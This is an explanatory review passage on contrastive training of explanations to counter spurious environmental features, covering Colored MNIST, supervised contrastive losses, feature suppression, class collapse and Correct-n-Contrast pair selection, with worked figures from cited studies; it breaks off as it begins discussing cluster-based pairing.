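# Contrastive training of explanations as a defence against spurious environmental features

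## What problem is the method meant to solve?

A common fault in machine learning is that a model learns features of the environment that correlate with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. It may recognise cows by the pasture behind them, or tumours by the way one hospital stains its tissue samples. Contrastive training of explanations is a proposed defence. It trains the model's explanations as well as its answers, where an explanation is the part of an input, or the set of concepts, that supposedly accounts for a prediction. The training pushes explanations to be similar within a class and dissimilar between classes. No single paper defines the method; its parts come from separate work on images, graphs and learned concepts.

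### Environments and spurious features

An environment is the set of conditions under which people collected some data, such as one hospital, one camera location or one well of a laboratory plate. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) argues that researchers should keep data from different environments apart during training, because shuffling them together destroys the evidence about which patterns are stable. It calls a correlation spurious when we have no reason to expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past.

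A spurious feature correlates with the label in the training environments but not reliably in others. Relying on one makes a model's predictions worse under distribution shift, a difference between the data the model was trained on and the data it is later applied to. Data from the training environments is in-distribution, and data from environments not used in training is out-of-distribution.

Many cases come from medicine and biology. In *Supervised Contrastive Learning of Environment-Invariant Representations*, Makino, Park and colleagues (2025) describe how hospitals stain tissue differently and how cell images carry traces of the laboratory, or even the single well, they came from. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, cite a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner. They add that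 deciding what is spurious takes domain expertise. For example, a hospital tag on a hand X-ray has no clinical bearing on the patient's age, but this cannot be determined from the pixels alone. Some differences between environments are also informative. A cancer centre sees more tumours, so a model that discards every trace of the hospital may discard something useful.

### Colored MNIST

The standard toy version of the problem is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from MNIST, a dataset of grey handwritten digits. They labelled digits from 0 to 4 as 0 and digits from 5 to 9 as 1. They then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that the digit's shape agrees with the final label 75% of the time in every environment. Finally, they coloured each digit to match its final label, red for 1 and green for 0, but with an error rate that depends on the environment. Colour agrees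 with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. *Fishr* (2021), which reuses the set-up, gives the target as 75% test accuracy, the score of a model that ignores colour and reads only shape.

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error on the pooled training data. The table shows what this implies for 400 images, 200 from each of the two training environments.

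| Images out of 400 | Both shape and colour match the label | Only colour matches | Only shape matches | Neither matches | Correct if the model follows colour | Correct if the model follows shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training (pooled) | 255 | 85 | 45 | 15 | 340 | 300 |
| Test | 30 | 10 | 270 | 90 | 40 | 300 |

Shape and colour point to different answers in 130 of the 400 training images, and colour is right in 85 of those. A method that minimises only training error should therefore follow colour. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the task to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and calculated the best predictor under squared error. On a scale from −1 (label 0) to +1 (label 1), its output is about 0.89 when both bits indicate label 1. When shape indicates label 0 and colour indicates label 1, the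 output is still positive, at 0.31, so the predictor uses shape only to adjust its confidence. At test it is wrong 90% of the time, and its loss is about twice that of a predictor that always outputs zero, which favours neither label.

Real networks behave much the same way. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network with ERM that scored 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% at test. Colour alone can give only 85% in training, so the network had probably memorised some images too. The same procedure on grey images scored 73.0% at test, so the network could learn shape. The problem persists in newer networks. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, started from a ResNet-50, a large pretrained image network, and ordinary training still reached only 33% average accuracy on their version of the task.

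The pooled data don't show that colour is unreliable, but comparing the environments does. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, while shape agrees 75% of the time in both. Methods that don't use explanations can exploit this difference. Arjovsky and colleagues introduced invariant risk minimisation, which penalises a model when the best classifier on top of its internal representation differs between environments. It reached 66.9% accuracy at test. However, Kamath and colleagues proved that its practical version can generalise worse than ordinary training (ERM) on closely related tasks. Training on explanations has to be judged against such methods as well as ERM.

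Several papers use the name Colored MNIST for other tasks. Makino and colleagues, for instance, have the model classify all ten digits and make every test digit white. Scores from different versions are not comparable.

### Embeddings and three kinds of explanation

Before a neural network classifies an image, it turns the image into a vector of numbers called an embedding. Images that the network treats alike get embeddings that are close together. If a network relies on colour to classify digits, the embedding of a red 3 will tend to be closer to that of a red 8 than to that of a green 3.

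Because people reuse embeddings, a spurious feature in one can spread to other models. *HERO* (2026), which presents a model for tissue images, warns that if a pathology foundation model stores the medical centre, scanner or stain in its embeddings, every model built on top inherits the problem. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests for this. The benchmark, which covers 28 biological classes from 34 centres, examines which images are neighbours in the embedding space and measures how far shared biology, rather than a shared medical centre, accounts for the grouping.

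Explanations come in three forms in this literature.

An attribution map scores each region of an input by how much it contributed to the prediction. Grad-CAM, a common method, weights each feature map in a late layer of the network by how strongly the class score responds to it, adds the weighted maps together and keeps the positive part. For a photograph of a dog on a beach, the map would ideally be bright over the dog and dark over the sand.

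An explanatory subgraph is a piece of a graph, which is a network of nodes and links such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, use artificial graphs whose label depends on whether they contain a small "house" or a "cycle". In training, the house mostly appears with a hexagon, and the graphs that contain it mostly have green nodes. The right explanation is the house without the hexagon, and the prediction should not depend on the colour of the nodes.

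A concept vector lists how strongly each of several learned concepts is present. *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning* (Sinha, Xiong and Zhang, 2024) describes a design in which a second network gives each concept a relevance score. Suppose three concepts correspond to a closed loop, a straight stroke and redness. A red 9 might then have the concept vector (0.9, 0.8, 1.0), and relevance scores of (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) would show that the prediction depends mainly on redness. In practice the concepts have no names, so a person has to work out what each one stands for.

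The term "explanation embedding" covers an encoded subgraph, a concept vector and an attribution map in vector form, but a result for one kind may not apply to another. In the design of Chen and colleagues, the classifier receives only the extracted subgraph, so a hexagon left out of the explanation is also left out of the classifier's input. Sinha and colleagues likewise compute the prediction from the concepts. An attribution map, however, is computed from a network that still receives the whole image, so changing the map does not guarantee a matching change in what the network uses. Maps also score locations in the image, while a concept can represent a property such as colour.

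### Three aims that are easy to confuse

Researchers who train explanations have three aims, often in the same paper. The first is for predictions to stay accurate under a distribution shift. The second is explanation consistency, which means that the explanation stays the same when the environment changes. The third is faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, and argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree.

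A faithful explanation of the ordinary Colored MNIST model has to point to colour, because the model uses colour. Adebayo and colleagues based their 2022 experiments on this principle. They trained models to depend on a planted hospital tag, stripe or blurred background, and counted an explanation as correct if it attributed the model's output entirely to the planted signal. The explanation of the Colored MNIST model can also be perfectly consistent, pointing to colour in both training environments and in the test environment, where the model is nearly always wrong. A model can therefore be unsafe to deploy even when its explanations are faithful and consistent.

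Explanations can also be consistent without being faithful to the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the attribution maps before and after. Maps from one popular method, Guided Backpropagation, barely changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the model. When the network had been trained on randomly shuffled labels, the same method still gave positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit. Such a map will look stable in any environment where digits have outlines. Simple gradients and Grad-CAM responded to the randomisation and passed the checks.

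A network can pass those checks and still rely on a colour rule. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) used a ten-digit version of Colored MNIST in which each digit has its own colour in training and the colours are shuffled or inverted at test. The network scored 100% in training and 23% at test. When it classified a zero in the colour of the nines as a nine, the Grad-CAM map highlighted the zero. Anyone checking the map would conclude that the network was using the right object, and in a sense it was, since the colour is on the same pixels as the shape. The map correctly shows where the evidence is, but not whether that evidence is colour or shape. This makes Colored MNIST a harder test of attribution maps than a photograph with a misleading background, where the spurious feature is in a separate part of the image.

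Explanations can also change while predictions stay correct. Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, show wildlife photographs that models classify correctly even though the explanation maps highlight tree branches. Such a map can sometimes reveal a hidden weakness, but *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that maps from a single attribution method cannot show whether the model changed or the method responded to some other difference. In a study of chest X-ray classifiers, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), a shift in the maps likewise did not by itself show that the decisions had become less reliable. On data from one new hospital, maps from one network became less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings, while maps from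 another network became more concentrated overall.

Papers use "fidelity" in different senses, which makes these ideas harder to keep straight. Li and colleagues use "explanation fidelity" as a measure of explanation quality, while elsewhere "fidelity" often means faithfulness. Sinha and colleagues use "concept fidelity" to mean that examples of the same class get similar concepts, which is a kind of consistency.

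### The hope, and what depends on it

The hope is to achieve the three aims together. If training compares a red 7 with a green 7 and pushes their explanations to be similar, the explanations can share shape but not colour. If the prediction depends on what the explanation contains, the model should then stop using colour. Chen and colleagues make the strong form of this claim for graphs, saying that learning from the right subgraphs is "immune to distribution shifts". Li and colleagues want each example's explanation to stay the same in every environment, and expect this to improve predictions. Medina and colleagues ask whether a penalty on attribution maps can make a classifier robust in a direct and interpretable way.

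The argument has two steps, and either can fail. First, the training must favour the stable feature, which depends on the contrastive loss and the examples it compares. Second, the model must predict from what its explanation shows, a requirement called faithfulness. If only the second step fails, the model still predicts from colour even though its explanations highlight shape.

That outcome would matter most to people who use explanations to check models, and the tools they already have work poorly. Adebayo and colleagues describe an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag. In their study of 200 people, none of the three explanation methods they tested helped participants detect a spurious signal they had not been told about. When participants knew what to look for, only a concept-based method helped, and only for visible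 signals. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports an earlier experiment in which people used attribution maps to judge whether a model relied more on an image or on a caption written into it. They were right 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

A map that highlights the hospital tag warns the engineer that the model is using it. Training that stops the model from using the tag also removes the highlight, but training that changes only the map hides the fault without fixing it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

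## How does a contrastive loss work, and why can it still learn a spurious feature?

A contrastive loss is a training objective that is low when embeddings that should be similar lie close together and embeddings that should differ lie far apart. Training favours whichever features separate the examples most easily, and these may not be the stable ones. Most research concerns embeddings of whole inputs, but the formulas are the same when the vectors represent explanations.

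### The self-supervised loss

The basic version needs no labels. SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, takes a batch of N images and makes two randomly altered copies of each, for example by cropping them and distorting their colours. Any of these 2N copies can be the anchor. Its positive, the example it should resemble, is the other copy of the same image. Its negatives, the examples it should differ from, are the 2N − 2 copies of other images. The loss for anchor i is:

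ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(zᵢ · zⱼ / τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ · zₐ / τ) ]

- zᵢ is the embedding of the anchor, and zⱼ is the embedding of its positive.
- zᵢ · zⱼ is their similarity. Every embedding has length 1, so the similarity runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction).
- Σₐ adds up the terms for every copy in the batch except the anchor itself, so it includes the positive and all the negatives.
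- τ is the temperature, a positive number that researchers choose before training.

The fraction works like the probability of picking the positive out of the batch. As it approaches 1, the loss approaches zero. Training minimises the average loss over all anchors.

Suppose the positive has a similarity of 0.8 to the anchor and the single negative has a similarity of 0.3. At a temperature of 0.5, the fraction is e^1.6 / (e^1.6 + e^0.6), or 0.731, and the loss is about 0.313. At a temperature of 0.1, the fraction is 0.993 and the loss is about 0.007.

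At a low temperature, pairs that the network already separates well therefore add almost nothing to the loss, and training concentrates on the difficult ones. For example, a second negative with a similarity of 0.75 would be nearly as close to the anchor as the positive. At a temperature of 0.5, it would count about 2.5 times as much in the denominator as the easy negative. At 0.1, it would count 90 times as much, and adding it would raise the loss from 0.007 to 0.478.

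### Adding class labels

Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, extended the loss to labelled data. In their version, every example in the batch with the anchor's label is a positive, and every example with a different label is a negative:

ℓᵢ = −(1 / |P(i)|) Σₚ log [ exp(zᵢ · zₚ / τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ · zₐ / τ) ]

P(i) is the set of the anchor's positives, |P(i)| is the size of that set, and zₚ is the embedding of one positive. The formula averages the earlier loss over all the positives. Taking the average inside the logarithm instead cut accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from 78.7% to 67.4%.

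An older relative, the triplet loss, compares each anchor with one positive and one negative:

ℓᵢ = max(0, zᵢ · zₙ − zᵢ · zₚ + m)

Here zₙ is the embedding of the negative, and m is a margin, the similarity gap that training should reach. With similarities of 0.8 and 0.3, the gap is 0.5. A margin of 0.2 gives a loss of zero, so the network learns nothing from that triplet, while a margin of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.1. Most triplets soon become too easy, so users of this loss have to search for hard ones. Khosla and colleagues describe their loss as a generalisation of this one to many positives and negatives, and show that hard examples automatically have the largest effect on training.

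### The layer that researchers throw away

Both SimCLR and the supervised method place a small network, the projection head, on top of the main network, or encoder. Training computes the loss from the head's output. After training, researchers discard the head and use the encoder's output. In the supervised method, they then freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on its output.

This is odd because it discards the vectors that training optimised, but Chen, Kornblith and colleagues found that the layer before the head gave results more than 10% better than the layer after it. They suggested that the loss makes the head's output insensitive to the alterations, so the head removes information, such as colour or orientation, that a later task may need. *Unraveling Projection Heads in Contrastive Learning* (2023) similarly describes the head as a buffer that protects the encoder's features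 from distortion by the loss.

*Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* (Xue, Gan and colleagues, 2024) gives a more exact account for a linear encoder and a linear head. Both layers multiply a given feature by the same factor, so imbalances between features grow with depth. If one feature has three times the weight of another before the head, it has nine times the weight after it. With non-linear layers, the encoder can retain features that are completely absent from the head's output.

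That helps with transfer to new tasks but can be a weakness when the goal is to remove a spurious feature. Even if the loss makes the head's output ignore colour, the encoder's output may still contain it, and a classifier trained on that output can use it. The defence therefore depends on whether the final prediction uses the vectors that the loss acted on.

### Why class labels do not remove colour

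A supervised contrastive loss discourages reliance on colour in Colored MNIST when it pulls together red and green images with the same label. But such pairs are in the minority in the pooled training data, where colour matches the label 85% of the time and shape 75%. Two random images with the same label share a colour if colour matches the label in both or in neither, which happens 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for the other cases.

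| Pair of training images | Same colour | Same shape class (0–4 or 5–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | 74.5% | 62.5% |
| Different labels | 25.5% | 37.5% |

Colour therefore separates positives from negatives better than shape does. Suppose an encoder places each image at one of two points, depending on the value of a single feature, and sets the distance between the points to minimise the loss. In a large batch, if the feature is colour, the supervised loss is 0.125 lower than that of a network that gives every image the same embedding. If the feature is shape, it is only 0.032 lower. These figures are the same at any commonly used temperature.

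An encoder that stores both features can do at least as well as one that stores colour alone. An encoder that stores shape and ignores colour would work in the test environment, but it never minimises the loss. Larger batches and longer training don't help, because the error is in the statistics of the pairs. Only a different choice of pairs, or another term in the loss, can change which encoder has the lowest loss.

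### What the alterations decide

Without labels, what the network learns depends on how the program alters the images. The two copies of an image are positives, so only features that survive in both can help match them. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues found that when the only alteration is cropping, two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, and a colour histogram is enough to tell which crops belong together. The network can then solve the training task almost perfectly without learning much about the objects.

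Distorting the colours at random removes this shortcut. Increasing the distortion from one-eighth strength to full strength raised the accuracy of a linear classifier on the embeddings from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change lowered the accuracy of a network trained directly on labels from 77.0% to 75.7%. On Colored MNIST, recolouring each copy at random would make colour useless for matching, but cropping alone would not.

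This works when somebody knows which feature is spurious and can alter it without damaging the useful ones. Other shortcuts are harder to alter than colour. *CytoNet* (2025), which presents a model for microscope images of the human cerebral cortex, compares that model with SimCLR. For four randomly chosen image patches, the paper shows the patches with the most similar SimCLR embeddings. The matches mostly shared tissue structure and blood vessel patterns, but often came from a different brain area. The sample is small, but it shows a shortcut that standard alterations did not remove.

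*Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020) describes another difficulty, which is that a feature irrelevant to one task may be what another task has to predict. In photographs of faces, self-supervised training learned ethnicity well but age and gender poorly. Any alteration that removed ethnicity, the dominant attribute, would have made ethnicity harder to predict.

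### Feature suppression

These cases are examples of feature suppression, in which a network learns an easy feature and fails to learn a harder one that is also present. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, built datasets to measure it. In one experiment they placed two handwritten digits on a blank canvas, keeping one at 20 × 20 pixels and enlarging the other. After training, they tested how accurately a linear classifier could identify the 20 × 20 digit from the embedding. The table gives its accuracy for different sizes of the other digit.

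| Training | 20 × 20 | 50 × 50 | 60 × 60 | 80 × 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with labels | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 39.9% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 20.3% |
| Untrained network | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.5% |

SimCLR learned almost nothing about a small digit when a large one appeared beside it. A lower temperature delayed the failure but did not prevent it.

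In another experiment, they attached a random number to each image, in extra channels that the alterations left unchanged. Both copies of an image had the same number, so the network could rule out every negative with a different number. A few random bits stopped the network from learning the digits in the images at all, whatever the batch size or the variant of the loss. The bits did much less harm to a variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input. A hospital's stain could have a similar effect, since it survives cropping and would let the network rule out negatives from hospitals that stain differently.

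Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved that the problem comes partly from the loss itself. In an idealised case with independent, evenly distributed features and an unlimited number of negatives, an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss whether it keeps any one feature or discards it completely. A low loss therefore does not show that the network has learned the feature that matters.

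A lower loss can accompany a worse result. The same researchers trained 33 encoders on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss tended to make fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. High temperatures favoured colour, while low temperatures favoured shape and texture at colour's expense.

A second proof explains the trade-off by showing that if the anchor, its positive and all its negatives share a feature, the best encoder discards it, because that feature can't help tell them apart. A low temperature concentrates training on negatives that resemble the anchor in the features the network already uses, which pushes the network to learn other features. Researchers can use the same principle to remove a feature on purpose, by choosing positives and negatives that share it with the anchor.

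### Why suppression happens, and what later work changed

The explanation of feature suppression has changed since 2020. Li, Fan and colleagues attributed it to optimisation. A short embedding has to drop some information, and they proved that training a longer embedding can stall at the best solution for a short one. They also calculated that the loss at that point can be very close to the lowest possible. Robinson and colleagues proved that perfect optimisation would not be enough to prevent suppression, because some of the best solutions also drop features.

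In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) asked which of the best solutions training finds. Because common training methods tend towards simple solutions, the researchers analysed the one with the smallest weights in a linear model. This solution drops the feature that defines the class in two situations. In the first, the embedding is too small to hold every feature, and the class feature is not among those that distinguish the examples best. A larger embedding solves this. When they repeated the random-number experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, widening the network from 4 to 128 raised class accuracy from 24% to 57%.

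In the second situation, there are very many irrelevant features, and the alterations disturb the class feature more than the irrelevant ones. Only better alterations help in this case, not a larger embedding. This matches the medical cases more closely, since cropping and blurring can damage the outline of a cell while leaving the stain intact. However, the irrelevant features in this theory are unrelated to the class, whereas a spurious feature correlates with the label in training. Adding labels can therefore help the model learn the class feature when the competing feature is irrelevant, but not when it is spurious.

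Researchers have also proposed changes to the training that try to make an embedding keep more features. Li, Fan and colleagues added a second task, reconstructing the input, which forces the embedding to retain more information. Robinson and colleagues shifted the embeddings during training to weaken whichever features the network was using, so that it had to learn others as well. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) trains in stages, each of which adds features that earlier stages missed. Keeping more features gives a later classifier access to shape, but it does not stop the classifier from using colour.

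The problem persists in recent work. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated two classes that differed in 2 measurements and added 16 measurements of pure noise. A classifier using SimCLR embeddings scored 58.0%, not far above guessing. The paper's own loss, which compares the variation between images with the variation between copies of one image, raised this to 85.3%. In a leukaemia diagnosis test, the new method classified 18 of 24 patients correctly, against 16 for SimCLR, but this difference is too small to be strong evidence that it works better.

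The clearest recent evidence comes from Tonmoy (2026), *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, which studied a model that learns to match sound recordings with captions. Adding a large collection of spoken words to the training data raised the model's accuracy at recognising keywords from 13% to 89%, but lowered its accuracy at recognising emotions from 35% to 21%. Training the model further on 29,428 clips whose captions all mentioned an emotion or a vocal sound such as laughter did not change its accuracy on emotion.

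A set of only 7,442 clips raised it to 51%. The actors in these clips spoke the same twelve sentences in six emotions, so the words could not distinguish the emotions. In the larger set, a caption such as "a man yelling, ducks nearby" differed from the others in so many ways that the model could use the ducks to find the right match. To test this explanation, Tonmoy kept the larger set's audio but made its captions less varied until emotion was what distinguished them. Accuracy on emotion rose by 8.9 points, averaged over three runs. Grouping clips with similar captions did not help on its own.

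The study concerns one model, and emotion is a useful feature there rather than a spurious one. But it supports the general rule that a network trained with a contrastive loss learns a feature when it cannot separate the positives from the negatives without that feature. In pooled Colored MNIST, the network can mostly separate them by colour.

### Class collapse

Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021) proved in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* that the supervised loss is lowest when all examples of a class have the same embedding and the points for the different classes are equally far apart. Two classes sit at opposite points, and three at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The proof assumes classes of equal size, an embedding with enough dimensions, no projection head, and an encoder flexible enough to put each training example anywhere. Real networks came close to this arrangement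 on small photographs. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, has the same optimum if the embeddings have limited length.

Class collapse discards everything that distinguishes members of the same class. If the classes are dogs and cats, the embedding no longer shows whether a dog is fluffy. If the labels are "tumour" and "healthy", the embedding would no longer separate one type of tumour from another.

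The theorem describes where the training examples end up, not which features the network uses to put them there. Collapse would give a red 7 and a green 7 the same embedding if both were in the training set with the same label, but in the ten-digit version of Colored MNIST that Stammer and colleagues used, each digit has its own colour in training. An encoder that uses only colour can therefore reach the lowest possible loss, with every class at its own point. An encoder that uses only shape can too, so the loss can't be used to tell them apart until the colours change.

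In the two-label version, neither shape nor colour predicts every label, so a network can collapse the classes completely only by memorising individual images, which guarantees nothing about new ones. Complete collapse may also be hard to achieve. Graf and colleagues found that the training time needed to fit the labels grew much faster with the supervised contrastive loss than with cross-entropy as they randomised more of the labels.

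Xue, Joshi and colleagues later proved that an encoder can collapse every class on the training data and still distinguish subclasses in new data. However, the simplest encoder that minimises the loss does lose the subclasses, and training tends to find simple solutions. The team trained a network on CIFAR-100 using only 20 broad labels and checked whether its embeddings distinguished the 100 finer classes. Accuracy on the finer classes rose for about 200 passes through the data and then fell, while accuracy on the broad labels kept improving.

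The usual remedy is to mix the supervised loss with the self-supervised one, which pushes apart different images of the same class. In the same CIFAR-100 experiment, a mixture raised accuracy on the finer classes from 26% to 41%. In *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) derived exactly how large a share of the self-supervised loss is needed to prevent collapse at the optimum. With ten classes and many examples of each, the share must exceed 55% at a temperature of 0.5 and 80% at 0.9. At the common setting of 0.1, a very small share is enough.

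They also trained networks on 100 classes of photographs and tested the embeddings on eleven other datasets. Average accuracy was 68.0% with the supervised loss alone, 63.1% with the self-supervised loss alone and 69.1% with an equal mixture of the two. A moderate spread within each class worked best, although the gain over the supervised loss alone was small.

A mixed loss can restore the spurious feature along with useful detail, unless the alterations or the choice of pairs treat the two differently. Images within a class differ in the type of tumour, but also in the hospital's stain. The self-supervised part of the loss preserves any difference that survives the alterations, whether it comes from biology or staining.

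## Which pairs make the loss ignore the environment?

Taking the anchor and its positives from different environments barely helps on Colored MNIST. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, so two images with the same label, one from each environment, have the same colour 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. Random pairs with the same label from the pooled data have the same colour 74.5% of the time.

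To make colour useless, the pairs have to be chosen by colour. A positive should have the anchor's label but the other colour, and a negative should have the other label but the anchor's colour.

| Choice of pairs | Positives with the anchor's colour | Negatives with the anchor's colour |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs from the pooled data | 74.5% | 25.5% |
| Pairs from different environments | 74% | 26% |
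| Pairs chosen by colour | 0% | 100% |

Shape matches in 62.5% of positives and 37.5% of negatives in all three cases. When the pairs are chosen by colour, an encoder that stores only colour puts every positive far from the anchor and every negative right beside it, so its loss is higher than if it gave every image the same embedding. Storing shape still lowers the loss.

Pairing examples across environments works better when the spurious feature itself differs between them. If two hospitals use different stains, any pair of slides from the two hospitals differs in stain. In Colored MNIST, both environments contain red and green digits, and only the strength of the correlation between colour and label changes, so a pair from different environments can still share a colour. Chest tubes in X-rays are more like colour, since most hospitals have patients with and without them.

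Choosing pairs by the spurious feature normally requires a label for that feature on every example, which few datasets have. Most of the methods in this section try to do without such labels. (Another approach, SCIL, adds a penalty to the loss that depends on the environment.)

### Correct-n-Contrast

If a bird classifier relies mainly on the background, its answer "waterbird" is a fairly good sign that the background is water. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, use such predictions in place of labels for the spurious feature. Their method has four steps:

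1. Train a first model with ERM, using strong regularisation or few passes through the data so that it does not memorise the labels.
2. Record a prediction for every training example. The researchers did this by grouping the model's embeddings into as many clusters as there are classes and assigning a class to each cluster. On bird photographs, this matched the background better than the model's direct answers did.
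3. For each anchor, choose positives with the same label but a different prediction, and negatives with a different label but the same prediction.
4. Train a second model on a weighted sum of the supervised contrastive loss and cross-entropy.

Suppose the anchor is a gull over water that the first model classifies as a waterbird. Its positives are waterbirds that the first model misclassified as landbirds, mostly because they appear over land. Its negatives are landbirds that the first model misclassified as waterbirds, mostly because they appear over water. In most comparisons, the anchor therefore shares its background with the negative rather than the positive, so matching images by background would pick the wrong class.

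The second model has no projection head, so the loss acts on the same vectors that the classifier uses. Adding a head lowered accuracy on the hardest group of birds from 88.5% to 82.4%. Training the encoder first and then fitting a classifier to its frozen output gave 84.0%. When the encoder kept training in that second stage, the model went back to behaving much like one trained with ERM.

These figures are worst-group accuracies. A group is a combination of class and spurious feature, such as waterbirds over land, and worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets:

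- **Coloured digits:** a version of Colored MNIST with five classes and five colours, in which 99.5% of training digits have the colour associated with their class.
- **Waterbirds:** birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto other backgrounds, with 95% of training images showing the expected background.
- **CelebA:** photographs of celebrities, labelled as blond or not. Only 6% of the blond celebrities are men.
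- **CivilComments:** online comments, labelled as toxic or not, where mentions of groups such as Muslims or women correlate with the label.

The table gives worst-group accuracy. Just Train Twice also uses a first model's mistakes, but shows those examples to the second model more often. Group DRO minimises the loss on the worst group and needs true labels for the spurious feature.

| Method | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
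|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0% | 62.6% | 47.7% | 58.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 74.5% | 83.8% | 81.5% | 69.3% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 77.4% | 88.5% | 88.8% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | 78.5% | 89.9% | 88.9% | 69.8% |

Correct-n-Contrast comes close to the method that uses the true labels. But Just Train Twice, which also uses the first model's mistakes, achieves most of the same gain over ERM without a contrastive loss, so much of the gain comes from using those mistakes. The contrastive pairs add 3 to 7 points on images and nothing on text.

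The researchers also varied the rule for choosing pairs, with these worst-group accuracies:

| Positives | Negatives | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label | Different label | 62.3% | 61.5% |
| Same label, different prediction | Different label | 82.2% | 79.2% |
| Same label, different prediction | Same prediction | 86.1% | 75.0% |
| Same label, different prediction | Different label, same prediction | 88.5% | 88.8% |

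The ordinary supervised contrastive loss (first row) did no better than ERM on Waterbirds, as the calculation for pooled Colored MNIST would suggest. Changing the positives brought most of the improvement on both datasets, and restricting the negatives brought the rest.

Negatives also matter because pulling examples together is not enough to remove the spurious feature. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss with the plain distance between the anchor and its positives. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed about the same, at 88.9%, but average accuracy fell from 90.9% to 82.3%. Examples of the same class with different backgrounds ended up closer together than before, yet the embeddings contained more information about the background, so a small distance between embeddings is weak evidence that they no longer encode the spurious feature.

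### When the first model is a poor guide

The first model's predictions have to depend on the spurious feature. If the model has mostly learned to recognise birds, it will misclassify images with unusual birds instead of images with unusual backgrounds. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the predictions matched the spurious feature for 94.7% of Waterbirds images and 84.0% of CelebA images.

To measure the effect of errors, they gave the method the true colours of the coloured digits, with a share replaced at random. Worst-group accuracy was 80.6% with no errors, 76.5% with 1% of the colours replaced, 61.3% with 10% and 53.2% with 25%. The accuracy of Just Train Twice fell further, from 78.4% to 43.6%.

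The damage is large because the useful examples, digits with an unexpected colour, make up only about 0.5% of the digits. Replacing 10% of the colour labels causes about 8% of the digits to be wrongly marked as unexpected, so the false cases outnumber the real ones by about 16 to 1. Most of the positives labelled as differing from the anchor in colour then have the same colour as the anchor.

The method's theoretical guarantee is also weaker when some groups are rare. Zhang and colleagues proved that, within a class, the gap between worst-group loss and average loss is at most the sum of two terms. The first is proportional to the average distance between embeddings of examples that differ in the spurious feature, and the second grows as the smallest group shrinks. With two groups per class and 95% confidence, the second term is about 5% of the highest possible loss if the smallest group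 has 10,000 examples, but 54% if it has 100. The bound therefore allows a large gap when a group is small, even if the embeddings are close together.

The method also needs some labels for the spurious feature. The researchers chose the first model by looking for the largest gap between average and worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Measuring that gap requires knowing which group each validation example belongs to, so someone must already have identified the spurious feature.

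### Choosing pairs by cluster

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, object that methods that rely on a first model's mistakes fail when that model makes almost none. Their ERM model classified about 99% of its training examples correctly. Stopping training early would leave more mistakes, but someone who receives only the finished model cannot do this.

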